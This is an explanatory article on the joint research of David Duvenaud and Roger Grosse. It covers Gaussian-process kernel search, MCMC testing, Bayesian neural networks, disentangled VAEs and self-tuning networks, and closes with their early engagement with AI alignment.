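# David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse: their joint research from the Automatic Statistician to Anthropic

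## The Automatic Statistician, 2013 to 2014

David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse are machine learning professors at the University of Toronto who have also done research at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Both have turned to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, even when the systems are very capable. They began working together earlier, in 2013, on a statistics program that looked for structure in a set of measurements and picked a model to match, a job that normally took an expert. They later worked on far larger models, whose structure nobody had picked and few people could interpret, and they have since diverged on what to do about them.

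In 2013 both men were doctoral students, Duvenaud at Cambridge and Grosse at MIT. Carl Rasmussen supervised Duvenaud and Zoubin Ghahramani advised him, according to the acknowledgements in Duvenaud's thesis, *Automatic Model Construction with Gaussian Processes* (2014). Rasmussen had co-written the standard textbook on Gaussian processes. Grosse worked with the computer scientist William Freeman and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum.

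### Gaussian processes and kernels

Regression means learning a function from examples, such as one that predicts future monthly passenger numbers from past ones. The familiar way is to pick a formula, such as a straight line, and fit its coefficients. A Gaussian process instead uses a probability distribution over functions, with no need to pick a formula. It is called Gaussian because the function's values at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Its mean, which people usually set to zero, and its kernel determine the distribution. The kernel, k(x, x′), is the covariance between the function's values at x and x′, or loosely, how closely those two values should vary together.

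Write X for the inputs with known values, y for the values, and K for the matrix of kernel values between every pair of those inputs. The prediction at a new input x₀ is then a Gaussian with

mean: k(x₀, X) K⁻¹ y

variance: k(x₀, x₀) − k(x₀, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x₀)

The mean is a weighted sum of the observations, with weights determined by the kernel. The variance is smaller near the data and larger away from it. If the measurements are noisy, the noise variance is added to the diagonal of K. The method gives a curve and a reliable estimate of the uncertainty around it, provided that the kernel suits the data. The early work used four basic kernels.

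| Kernel | k(x, x′) | Functions it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential (SE) | σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²) | smooth, local variation |
| Periodic (PER) | σ² exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/p) / ℓ²) | patterns that repeat with period p |
| Linear (LIN) | σ₀² + σ₁²(x − c)(x′ − c) | straight lines |
| Rational quadratic (RQ) | σ² (1 + (x − x′)² / 2αℓ²)^(−α) | variation on several scales at once |

Here σ sets the vertical scale, and the lengthscale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs must be before their values stop resembling each other.

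The sum or product of two valid kernels is also a valid kernel. If f₁ and f₂ are independent and have kernels k₁ and k₂, then f₁ + f₂ has kernel k₁ + k₂, so LIN + PER describes a repeating pattern on top of a straight trend. Multiplying kernels is more like a logical AND, since two values are closely related only if both kernels are high. SE × PER gives a pattern that repeats but slowly changes shape, LIN × PER gives a cycle whose swings grow, and LIN × LIN gives a quadratic curve.

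Experts could build kernels by hand. Rasmussen's textbook spends four pages building one for the carbon dioxide record from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. Most users didn't, and in an April 2013 talk, *Automated Model Construction through Compositional Grammars*, Duvenaud complained that the squared exponential kernel had become the default through inertia. That kernel smooths well between data points but predicts poorly past the last one, because it doesn't model a trend or seasonal pattern that could be carried forward.

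### Searching for a kernel

Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues (2013) remedied this by treating the choice of kernel as a search problem in *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. James Lloyd was a fellow student at Cambridge, and the other coauthors were Grosse, Tenenbaum and Ghahramani. The search space is defined by a small grammar and contains every expression that can be built from the four basic kernels using + and ×.

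1. Try each basic kernel on its own, on each input variable.
2. Take the best-scoring expression so far and generate everything one move away. A move adds a basic kernel to any part of the expression, multiplies any part by a basic kernel, or swaps one basic kernel for another.
3. Fit the parameters of every candidate. Parameters inherited from the previous expression start at their old values, new ones start at random with several restarts, and a gradient method adjusts them all together.
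4. Score the candidates, keep the winner and return to step 2.

The fitting step maximises the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data after averaging over all the functions that the kernel allows:

log p(y) = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log det K − ½ N log 2π

The first term rewards fit, and the second penalises flexibility, because a kernel that allows many different functions spreads its probability thinly across them. But the kernel's parameters are also fitted to the data, which still favours longer expressions, so the score subtracts a penalty for each parameter. This gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), log p(D | M) − ½ |M| log N, where D is the data, |M| is the number of parameters in the model M and N is the number of data points. For a series of 400 points, the penalty is about 3 per parameter, so a new parameter improves the score only if it makes the data more than about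 twenty times as probable.

The stopping rule is blunt: the time-series searches ran to a depth of ten.

Monthly totals of international airline passengers in the 1950s show what comes out. In Duvenaud's talk the chosen kernel is SE × (LIN + LIN × (PER + RQ)), which looks forbidding until one multiplies it out:

SE × LIN + SE × LIN × PER + SE × LIN × RQ

Since a sum of kernels means a sum of functions, the forecast splits into three curves. SE × LIN is the trend, which is nearly straight but free to bend. SE × LIN × PER is the yearly cycle. LIN makes its swings grow over time, and SE lets its shape drift. SE × LIN × RQ captures irregular medium-term deviations, which also grow. The residuals are tiny. The talk plots them on an axis from −5 to 5, compared with −200 to 600 for the series itself. Splitting the forecast requires no further fitting. If K₁ is the kernel matrix of one component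 and K₂ that of all the rest, the best estimate of the first component is K₁(K₁ + K₂)⁻¹ times the fitted curve. Duvenaud admits in his thesis that neither he nor his coauthors had considered SE × LIN × PER before the search chose it.

### How well it worked

The paper also tested the search on artificial data with a known answer, because a plausible decomposition of airline traffic could be luck. The authors drew functions from seven composite kernels, sampled each at 300 points and added noise. When the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, the search recovered four of the seven expressions exactly. In another case it returned SE instead of the closely related RQ, and in another it added some spurious linear terms. The one clear error was SE + RQ, for which it returned only SE. When signal and noise were equal, the search mostly returned simpler expressions, though for SE + RQ it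 reported a periodic pattern that was not there. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, it found nothing in two cases.

Duvenaud, Grosse and their coauthors tested extrapolation by training on the first part of the airline series, from 10% to 90% of it, and predicting the rest. The kernels found by the search beat linear regression and several fixed kernels at every training size. The result is strong, but it comes from a single series with unusually tidy structure.

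The method's advantage was smaller on standard prediction benchmarks. Duvenaud and colleagues had the lowest error on all five datasets, which had between 4 and 13 input variables, but they called the margins insubstantial. Their mean squared error was 0.044 against 0.045 on one dataset, and 0.082 against 0.092 on the Housing data, where the gain was among the largest. The runner-up was often the additive Gaussian process, an earlier method of Duvenaud's. Searching for structure helps when the task is to continue a pattern beyond the data. It matters much less when the test points lie among the training points, where a generic smoother is adequate.

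The researchers knew that the search had weaknesses. It is greedy, so if an expression pays off only after two moves and the first scores badly, the search may never reach it. The fitting can get stuck, because in periodic data any whole multiple of the true period fits fairly well. The search is also slow. An expression with three basic kernels and one input variable has 49 neighbours, before removing duplicates, and fitting each one to N data points means repeatedly inverting an N × N matrix, which takes time that grows as N³. Duvenaud puts the practical limit for exact calculation at a few thousand data points. Scaling became a research problem of its own, as the title of *Scaling up the Automatic Statistician* (2017) suggests. Duvenaud also acknowledges a flaw in the score, BIC, which assumes that the data points are independent once the parameters are fixed. This is false for every kernel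 except pure noise. The researchers tried BIC first because it was simple, and it worked tolerably.

### Where the grammar came from

The Cambridge researchers knew Gaussian processes. The idea of searching a grammar of models came from MIT. *Exploiting compositionality to explore a large space of model structures* (Grosse, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2012) had applied it to tables of data with no target to predict.

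Their models represent a table as sums and products of simpler random matrices. G stands for a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, M for one that assigns each row to a single cluster, B for one of yes-or-no features, and C for one that accumulates values over time. Every search starts from G, the assumption that the table has no structure, and each rule of the grammar replaces one letter with a more complex expression. Replacing G with MG + G describes rows that fall into clusters, each with a centre plus some scatter. Applying a similar rule to the matrix of centres gives M(GMᵀ + G) + G, in which the columns cluster too. Three rounds of replacement produce 2,496 models, including many that researchers had previously published separately.

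Nobody could hand-write fitting code for 2,496 models, so Grosse wrote an algorithm for each rule and reused the fit of the simple model as the starting point for the complex one. The search kept the three best models at each level and stopped when a further level improved the prediction of held-out rows and columns by less than a set threshold. In most of the experiments, keeping only the best model would have produced the same result, which is presumably why the kernel search could be purely greedy.

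On synthetic tables, the search by Grosse and colleagues recovered seven of ten structures perfectly as long as the noise was no stronger than the signal. On small patches of natural images, it first chose a low-rank model, then sparse coding, then a model of how the sparse coefficients vary together. Vision researchers had developed these models in the same order over many years. On US Senate votes from 2009 and 2010, the search grouped the senators along party lines.

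According to Duvenaud's thesis, he, Lloyd and Grosse developed the idea for the kernel work together, inspired by Grosse's 2012 paper, and jointly wrote the first code; Lloyd ran most of the experiments, and Duvenaud drew most of the figures. In the acknowledgements, Duvenaud writes that Grosse "constantly surprised me by pointing out basic unsolved questions about decades-old methods".

### A program that writes its own report

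Kernel expressions are hard to understand without knowing about kernels, so the same five authors, with Lloyd now first author, built a system that translated them into natural language. They described it in *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2014), presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They called the result "the beginnings of an automatic statistician", and the project kept the name.

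To translate an expression, the program multiplies it out into a sum of products, as with the airline data, and describes each product separately. Within a product, one kernel becomes the noun and the others become modifiers. PER becomes "a periodic function", and LIN adds "with linearly varying amplitude". A new element, a smooth switch that turns a function on or off at a certain date, adds "which applies until 1700".

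The 2013 search had modelled a record of solar activity from 1610 to 2011 poorly, because its grammar could not express the Maunder minimum, a flat stretch between 1645 and 1715 when sunspots almost vanished. With the switches, the new system reported a constant that applies from 1643 until 1716, and an approximately periodic function with a period of 10.8 years that applies outside those dates. Both match known features of solar activity. Lloyd and his co-authors also dropped the rational quadratic kernel, because it tended to blend a long-term trend and short-term wobbles into one component that no one could describe in a sentence.

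Some statements in these reports are doubtful. The complete solar report in Duvenaud's thesis lists nine components, including a constant that applies only from 1713 until 1719 and a fast-varying function whose spread grows with distance from 1843. The program does print a warning beside components that fail to reduce the error on held-out data, stating that they may be artefacts of the search.

Lloyd and colleagues tested accuracy by training nine methods on the first 90% of each of 13 time series and comparing their errors on the rest. Two of the nine were versions of their own system, one tuned for accuracy and one for readable output. With errors scaled so that the best method on each series scores 1, the accurate version had a median error of 1.07. The readable version had 1.45, still slightly better than the 1.54 of the best rival, a flexible family called spectral mixture kernels.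 Linear regression had 3.19. At least one of the two versions came first or tied for first on eight of the series, and linear regression was the most accurate method on one of the other five. The comparison left out autoregressive models, which predict each value from the ones before it and are standard in forecasting, so the claim to state-of-the-art accuracy holds only among regression methods.

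### Testing the code

Grosse, by then at Toronto, and Duvenaud, by then at Harvard, wrote one more paper in 2014, with no other coauthors. *Testing MCMC code* (Grosse and Duvenaud, 2014) is a short, practical paper that grew out of two blog posts. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of algorithms that draw samples from a complicated probability distribution by taking random steps, under rules that make them visit each region in proportion to its probability in the long run. MCMC code is hard to debug because its output is random, so there is no single right answer to compare it with, and a program with a mistake often produces sensible-looking results anyway.

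They recommend two checks. The first applies to samplers that update one variable x at a time given all the others, z. For any two values x and x′, the ratio p(x′ | z) / p(x | z) must equal p(x′, z) / p(x, z). This check involves no randomness, so a program can pick arbitrary values and test whether the ratios agree to ten decimal places. The second, which the econometrician John Geweke proposed in 2004, tests the whole sampler by comparing two ways of generating parameters and data. One draws the parameters and then the data directly from the model. The other alternates between updating the parameters with the sampler and regenerating the data from them. If the code is correct, both give the same distribution.

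To show how Geweke's test exposes small bugs, Grosse and Duvenaud deliberately changed 0.5 to 0.51 in one formula. In ordinary use, this makes an estimated variance about 2% too large, which no one would notice. Under Geweke's test, the error compounds. The data come out 2% too noisy, the next estimate is 4% too large, and the variance soon explodes. The test cannot locate the bug, so they advise running the exact checks first.

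None of this was new, as the paper says. Such testing mattered most for estimates of the marginal likelihood, which had guided the kernel search. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015), which cites the tutorial and uses the Geweke test, notes that a faulty sampler can produce believable samples and still give a worthless estimate of the marginal likelihood.

### From kernels to language models

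Duvenaud ended his thesis confident that large parts of model-building would be automated, but unsure which approach would succeed. One candidate was to build models by composing small, well-understood pieces. He acknowledged that another might be large neural networks, which can capture many kinds of structure without anyone composing the pieces by hand.

Ten years later, Duvenaud worked with Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues on *LLM Processes* (2024), in which a large language model makes the numerical predictions itself. Grosse was not an author. The user supplies some data points and, optionally, a plain-language description of the problem. The method then computes a probability distribution from the model's next-token probabilities. For example, the probability that a value lies between 1.0 and 1.1 is the probability of the token "1", times that of "." after "1", times that of "0" after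 "1.". Dividing by the width of the interval gives a density. The method uses only prompting, with no training.

Predicting several points at once raises a problem that Gaussian processes do not have. If the model predicts each point separately, the predictions are mathematically consistent but do not capture how the points depend on one another. If it predicts them in sequence, adding each prediction to the next prompt, accuracy improves, but the predictions depend on the order of the points. The authors leave the choice to the user.

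The open model Mixtral-8×7B, used with the sequential method, gave better predictive distributions than a Gaussian process on 10 of 12 test functions. But that Gaussian process used a single squared exponential kernel, the default that the 2013 search was designed to replace, so the experiment does not show how a language model would compare with a Gaussian process whose kernel was chosen for the data.

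The newer method has an advantage in using information given in words. The researchers gave Llama-3-70B the same two data points under different descriptions. When the numbers were described as January temperatures in Montreal, the model put about half of its probability below zero. When the month was changed to May, it moved that probability above zero. Given a description in which a share price goes to zero on day 30, it generated prices that did so. In a test on American house prices with only ten examples, adding columns of unlabelled numbers did not help, but adding the same numbers with labels such as "Number of Bedrooms" did. An expert would need a long time to express any of this information as a kernel, if it could be done at all.

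The Automatic Statistician produced an explanation from numerical data, whereas the method of Requeima and colleagues uses an explanation to produce numerical forecasts, and the reasons for those forecasts remain hidden inside the network. The forecasts also require far more computation than a Gaussian process, and Requeima and colleagues could not rule out that some of the housing data was in the models' training data.

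Work in this line has continued into 2026. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) pursues the same kind of forecast without generating numbers token by token. *AI4BayesCode* (2026) returns to explicit statistical models, with an AI writing the sampling code from a plain-language description. Its more than twenty checks would have been familiar to Grosse and Duvenaud in 2014. One compares the AI-written gradient with a reference calculation. Another allows AI-written Gibbs samplers, the kind used as the example in their tutorial, only in approved cases.

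## Joint papers with students in Toronto, 2016 to 2023

Grosse went from MIT to a postdoc at the University of Toronto and then joined its faculty, according to the Vector Institute's *Roger Grosse* page. Duvenaud followed in July 2016, after two years as a postdoc with Ryan Adams at Harvard. Both were founding members of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. Duvenaud dates his post there from September 2017. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, gave Grosse one of its AI chairs the same year, according to its *Roger Grosse* page.

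Gaussian processes provide error bars, and the kernel search had added readable components and settings that nobody needed to tune by hand. Ordinary neural networks had none of these features, and in much of their work with Toronto students, Duvenaud and Grosse tried to add them.

### Uncertainty from noisy weights

Ordinary training finds a single setting of a neural network's weights, and the predictions don't account for uncertainty about the weights. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over them. It combines a prior p(w) with the data D to get a posterior p(w | D), which is wide where the data don't determine the weights. For a network with millions of weights, nobody can compute the posterior exactly.

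Variational inference turns this into an optimisation problem. One picks a family of simple distributions, usually Gaussians, and looks for the member q(w) that maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The first term is the average fit to the data when the weights come from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior and is zero only if the two are identical. The ELBO equals the log marginal likelihood, the quantity that guided the kernel search, minus the divergence of q from the posterior. Since the marginal likelihood doesn't depend on q, raising the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior.

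The difficulty is choosing the family of distributions. A general Gaussian over a million weights has a covariance matrix with 10¹² entries. Treating the weights as independent reduces this to a million variances, but loses every correlation between them. In *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017), Guodong Zhang, Shengyang Sun, Duvenaud and Grosse found a compromise using an optimiser that Grosse had already developed for another purpose. Zhang and Sun were joint first authors, and the paper appeared at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

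James Martens and Grosse had published the optimiser, K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), in 2015 to speed up training. Plain gradient descent tends to overshoot in directions where the loss curves sharply and to crawl where it is flat. Natural gradient descent corrects for this by multiplying the gradient by F⁻¹, the inverse of the Fisher matrix. F is the covariance of the gradients of log p(y | x, w), with y drawn from the network's own predictions, and it serves as a measure of curvature. Unfortunately, F is as big as the covariance matrix above. K-FAC ignores the interactions between layers, and within each layer it uses a shortcut. If a is the layer's input and g the gradient at its output, then the gradient for the weight matrix is agᵀ. K-FAC treats a and g as independent, so that

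F = E[ggᵀ ⊗ aaᵀ] ≈ E[ggᵀ] ⊗ E[aaᵀ] = S ⊗ A

Here ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, F has 10¹² entries, while S and A have 10⁶ each. Inverting S ⊗ A only requires inverting S and A, and the natural gradient step for the layer becomes A⁻¹(∇W)S⁻¹.

What does this have to do with uncertainty? Suppose q is a Gaussian with mean μ and precision Λ, the inverse of its covariance. Zhang and colleagues worked out the natural gradient of the ELBO for both. The mean should move by Λ⁻¹ times the gradient of the log posterior, averaged over weights drawn from q. The precision should settle at

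Λ = −E_q[∇² log p(D | w) + ∇² log p(w)]

which is the average curvature, also over weights drawn from q. One random draw gives an unbiased estimate of such an average, and drawing from q just means adding noise to μ. An optimiser like K-FAC already keeps a running average F̄ of the curvature per training example. So variational inference requires only a small change to the training loop:

1. Draw w from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance (N F̄ + I/η)⁻¹, where N is the number of training examples and η is the variance of the prior.
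2. Compute the gradient at w on a batch of data, and update F̄.
3. Move μ by a natural gradient step, with a slight pull towards zero from the prior.

For a single weight with a very wide prior and 100 examples, each contributing a curvature of 4, the noise has variance 1/400, or a standard deviation of 0.05. If the log-likelihood is quadratic, that is exactly the width of the true posterior. If each example contributes a curvature of 0.04 instead, the standard deviation rises to 0.5. Noise scaled by the curvature fits a posterior, unlike noise of an arbitrary fixed size, because it is larger when the data constrain the weight less.

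The derivation isn't exact for real networks. Their true curvature can be negative, but a variance can't, so the authors used the Fisher matrix in place of the curvature. They called the K-FAC version noisy K-FAC. A simpler version, noisy Adam, treats the weights as independent and adds noise to the popular Adam optimiser. Emtiyaz Khan and colleagues developed a very similar method at the same time.

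Noisy K-FAC had the lowest error, or tied for it, on eight of ten standard regression datasets, against noisy Adam and two earlier Bayesian methods. Comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method used as the ground truth, is a better test of uncertainty. On a power-plant dataset, the variances from noisy K-FAC had a correlation of 0.83 with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, compared with 0.62 for noisy Adam and 0.51 for probabilistic backpropagation, one of the earlier methods. Modelling the correlations between weights evidently improved the results.

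The gain in accuracy was less reliable. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, noisy K-FAC classified 85.5% correctly and plain K-FAC 82.4%. Plain K-FAC reached 83.5% when its weights were pulled towards zero equally strongly, so the noise accounts for most of the difference. But with data augmentation and batch normalisation, two standard aids to training, plain K-FAC scored 92.1% and noisy K-FAC 92.0%. Good uncertainty estimates also did not always help in active learning, where a program chooses which example a person should label next. Choosing the example the program was least certain about sometimes did worse than choosing at random. On one dataset, even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had an error of 11.5 with examples chosen this way and 10.6 with random ones.

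Bae, Zhang and Grosse (2018) soon pointed out in *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* that the S ⊗ A form gets the variances of individual weights wrong, and added a correction. Duvenaud also lists a 2018 workshop paper with Grosse, Martens and others on Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that likewise adds noise to gradient steps. Grosse later used K-FAC to make influence functions practical to compute for large language models.

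### Separating the factors in an image

In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018), Ricky Chen, Xuechen Li and colleagues looked for parts of a network that people could interpret. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, selected the paper for an oral presentation. A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder maps an image x to a distribution q(z | x) over a short list of numbers z, the latent variables, and the decoder maps z back to an image. Training again maximises an ELBO, with z in place of the weights. The ELBO rewards accurate reconstruction and subtracts KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)), where the latent variables are independent under the prior p(z).

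Ideally, each latent variable would control one property of the image, such as size or rotation. Researchers call such a representation disentangled. In 2017 Irina Higgins and colleagues showed that multiplying the KL term by a number β greater than 1 often produces a disentangled representation. It was unclear why this worked, and their β-VAE modelled the images less well than a standard VAE.

The explanation by Chen and colleagues takes a few lines of algebra. Number the N training images, write q(z | n) for the encoder's output on image n, and let q(z) be the average of these distributions over all the images. Then

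log [q(z | n) / p(z)] = log [q(z | n) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)] + Σⱼ log [q(zⱼ) / p(zⱼ)]

because the added factors cancel. Averaging over the images and over z splits the KL term into three:

average KL = I(z; n) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

I(z; n) is the mutual information between the latent variables and the image, or how much one could learn from z alone about which image it was. The middle term, the total correlation, measures how far the latent variables depend on each other. For two that behave like fair coins, it is one bit if the coins always land the same way up and zero if they are independent. The remaining sum keeps each latent variable close to its prior.

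The β-VAE multiplies all of this by β, which pushes the latent variables towards independence but also penalises the information about the image that the decoder needs. Chen and colleagues applied β to the total correlation alone and named the result β-TCVAE. Computing q(z) exactly would require a pass through the whole dataset at every step, so they estimated it from small batches. The estimate is biased, but β-TCVAE needs no additional network, unlike FactorVAE, which Hyunjik Kim and Andriy Mnih developed independently with an equivalent penalty.

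Independence doesn't guarantee disentanglement. If two independent Gaussian variables of equal variance stand for size and rotation, then their sum and difference are also independent, and each of those mixes the two properties. So the authors needed a measure of success that would catch such mixing. Theirs is the mutual information gap, or MIG, for images whose K true factors v₁, …, v_K are known:

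MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z_best; vₖ) − I(z_second; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

For each factor, z_best and z_second are the latent variables that carry the most and second-most information about it, and H(vₖ) is the factor's entropy. A horizontal position with 32 equally likely values has an entropy of 5 bits. If one latent variable carries 4 bits and the second carries 1, the gap is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. If both carry 4 bits, the gap is zero.

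On synthetic images of flat shapes and of faces, β-TCVAE had the highest median MIG among the methods tested. Across 40 random starts at each value of β, models with lower total correlation had higher MIG. This is the direct evidence for the paper's explanation. But the worse half of the runs could still score poorly, and a user who doesn't know the true factors can't compute MIG to identify the good ones. Removing the penalty on mutual information altogether made no significant difference, although the authors blame that penalty for the failures of β-VAE at high β.

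On images of chairs, β-TCVAE found separate variables for the material and for the rotation of a swivel chair's legs, neither of which β-VAE had found. On photographs of celebrities it found 15 attributes, but moustaches shared a variable with glasses, and smiles shared one with shadow. Chen and colleagues claimed to have only some evidence, from simple datasets, that independence and disentanglement go together. The results roughly support that claim, but they fall well short of a plain-English report on what a model has learned.

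### Networks that tune their own settings

Ordinary training can't choose a hyperparameter such as the strength of regularisation, because the training loss is lowest with no regularisation at all. The usual remedy is to train a network many times with different values and keep the one that does best on separate validation data. Duvenaud had been trying to avoid this since his time at Harvard. In 2015 he, Dougal Maclaurin and Adams computed the gradient of the validation loss by differentiating through an entire training run, which, as Duvenaud describes it, let them optimise thousands of hyperparameters, but the method took a lot of computation. In *Self-Tuning Networks* (2019), Matthew MacKay, Paul Vicol, Jonathan Lorraine, Duvenaud and Grosse set out to tune the hyperparameters during a single training run.

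They treated tuning as bilevel optimisation, in which the quality of the outer variables depends on the solution of an inner problem. With hyperparameters λ, weights w, training loss L_T and validation loss L_V:

w\*(λ) = argmin over w of L_T(λ, w)

λ\* = argmin over λ of L_V(λ, w\*(λ))

The best-response function w\*(λ) gives the weights that training would reach for a given λ. For example, if the training loss is (w − 1)² + λw², the data favour w = 1 and the regulariser pulls w towards zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives w\*(λ) = 1/(1 + λ). If the validation loss is (w − 0.8)², it is lowest when 1/(1 + λ) = 0.8, or λ = 0.25.

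Gradient descent can also find the best λ if it takes the best response into account. The validation loss doesn't contain λ, so its direct derivative is zero, and using that alone would leave λ unchanged. By the chain rule, the full derivative is 2(w − 0.8) × dw\*/dλ. At λ = 0 this is 2 × 0.2 × (−1) = −0.4, so gradient descent increases λ.

A real network has no formula for w\*(λ). Lorraine and Duvenaud had proposed learning an approximation, ŵ(λ), with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Their local version alternates between training the hypernetwork and adjusting λ. In the first step, it adds random noise to λ and trains the hypernetwork to output weights with low training loss at the perturbed values, so that it learns how the weights should change with λ. In the second, it adjusts λ to lower the validation loss, using ŵ(λ) in place of the true best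 response. In the small case, a straight line fitted near λ = 0 would be roughly 1 − λ, which has the correct slope of −1.

But a hypernetwork that outputs millions of weights is unwieldy. MacKay and colleagues made it compact by giving each layer the form

Ŵ(λ) = W₀ + (Vλ) ⊙ W₁

where ⊙ scales each row of W₁ by the corresponding entry of Vλ. The layer has an ordinary weight matrix plus a correction, and the hyperparameters determine how strongly each row's correction applies. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and 15 hyperparameters, this needs about 2 million parameters, against 16 million if every weight had its own linear dependence on λ. The authors proved that the best response has a closely related form in a two-layer linear network with a particular regulariser. For deep networks the form is a guess that worked.

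If the random perturbations are too small, the hypernetwork learns the right weights but not how they change with λ. If they are too large, the relationship curves too much for a linear correction to fit. The method can adjust their size during training, though a fixed size worked best for the language model. Because it never differentiates the training loss with respect to λ, the method can also tune whole-number settings, such as how many holes to cut out of each training image.

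The authors tuned 7 hyperparameters of a language model on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, and 15 hyperparameters of an image classifier on CIFAR-10. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Method | Penn Treebank, test perplexity | CIFAR-10, test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 94.58 | 0.809 |
| Random search | 81.46 | 0.752 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 69.29 | 0.651 |
| Self-Tuning Network | 67.68 | 0.576 |

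Part of the advantage comes from changing the hyperparameters during training, which the other three methods in the table don't do. In a separate experiment, the researchers tuned only the rate of dropout, which randomly switches off units to prevent overfitting. The self-tuning network started with a low rate and raised it, reaching a test perplexity of 79.0, against 83.2 for the best fixed rate. An ordinary network that followed the same schedule reached 79.9, so most of the gain came from the schedule. An ordinary network that used the final rate of 0.78 throughout did worse, at 86.9.

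Bae and Grosse continued this work in 2020 with *Delta-STN*, which refined the approximation to the best response. In the same year, Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud dropped the hypernetwork and used the implicit function theorem to obtain the slope of the best response, which let them tune millions of hyperparameters at once.

### Cold starts and warm starts

The small case above has exactly one best w for each λ, and the theory behind self-tuning networks assumes the same. Large networks break this assumption because many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and the training algorithm determines which one results. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) studied the consequences in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*. All five authors except Fabian Pedregosa had written a workshop version a year earlier, *Implicit Regularization in Overparameterized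 Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2021).

They distinguish two procedures. A cold start retrains the network from the same initial weights w₀ every time the outer variables change, and ends at the solution nearest to w₀. A warm start carries on from the current weights. It is much cheaper, and self-tuning networks use it. Each warm-started update approximately solves

wₜ₊₁ = argmin over w of L_T(λₜ₊₁, w) + (ε/2)‖w − wₜ‖²

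so the weights move no further than they have to, and the result can depend on every value of λ along the way.

A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its weights start at (0, 0), and the outer variable is its only training point. That point is first x = (1, 0) with target 1, and later x = (0, 1) with target 1. Suppose each round of training moves the weights to the nearest exact fit. With a warm start, they move to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), which fits both points. With a cold start on the second point, they move to (0, 1), which gets the first point wrong. The warm-started weights therefore still contain information about the first point after it has been replaced.

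The 2021 paper demonstrates this on a network that had to separate two classes of points forming concentric rings. Its training set was only two artificial points, one per class, and the outer problem was to position them so that the network would do well on the real data. With warm starts, the two points moved along the boundary between the rings, and the network ended up almost as accurate as one trained on the real data directly. A new network trained from scratch on the final two points failed. The four coordinates of two points can't describe a ring, so the information must have gone into the first network's weights.

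A handful of hyperparameters can normally hold very little information about the validation data, so people trust the validation loss after tuning. Under warm starts, far more of that information can leak into the weights, and the final hyperparameters may be of little use for training another network. There was already a sign of this in the dropout experiment of MacKay and colleagues, where the final rate did very badly on its own.

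The outer problem can also have many equally good solutions. In another experiment, Vicol and colleagues adjusted the heights of 13 artificial points so that a curve fitted to them would pass through a single real one. All the approximations to the gradient solved the problem, but cruder ones led to larger changes in the points and smaller weights than better ones did. The choice of approximation therefore affects which solution is found, as well as how much computation is needed.

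### The students

Duvenaud's publication list includes ten refereed papers with Chen up to 2022, and Grosse is an author of only one of them. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, one of the ten, won a best paper award at NeurIPS in 2018. Li appears on four of Duvenaud's papers, one of them with Grosse. Lorraine appears on five and Vicol on four, each with Grosse on two. Zhang, Sun and MacKay each appear once, always with Grosse, and Zhang wrote the follow-up on noisy K-FAC with Grosse but without Duvenaud.

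These counts show only co-authorship, which does not establish formal supervision. Grosse did supervise Cem Anil's doctorate, together with Geoffrey Hinton, and Anil later wrote with both Grosse and Duvenaud at Anthropic.

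## The turn to alignment and the leave at Anthropic, to 2024

Both men took the arguments about AI risk seriously for years before they did much about them. Their research plans began to change around 2021, and by the end of 2023 both were working at Anthropic.

### Duvenaud, a hanger-on

Duvenaud spoke at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that studied threats to human survival, in January 2014 and July 2015. He lists no topics for these talks, so it is unclear whether they reflect an early interest in safety. In July 2015 he also spoke at DeepMind, Microsoft Research and two university laboratories, so his talk at the institute that month may just have been about his ordinary research.

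The evidence is better for 2017, when he co-organised a NeurIPS workshop on aligned artificial intelligence. In June 2018 he spoke at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on alignment. Yet none of his refereed papers from 2018 to 2022 has "safety" or "alignment" in its title.

In February 2022, Duvenaud called himself "a hanger-on to the AI safety world" in *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), one of a series of interviews with AI researchers about risk. He said his main research at the time would probably lead to better simulations of things like the weather, and that he had chosen it partly because it was fun and a small group could do it. He first guessed that he had spent 1,000 hours on safety research, then lowered the estimate to 400 or 500, and could not point to any concrete contribution.

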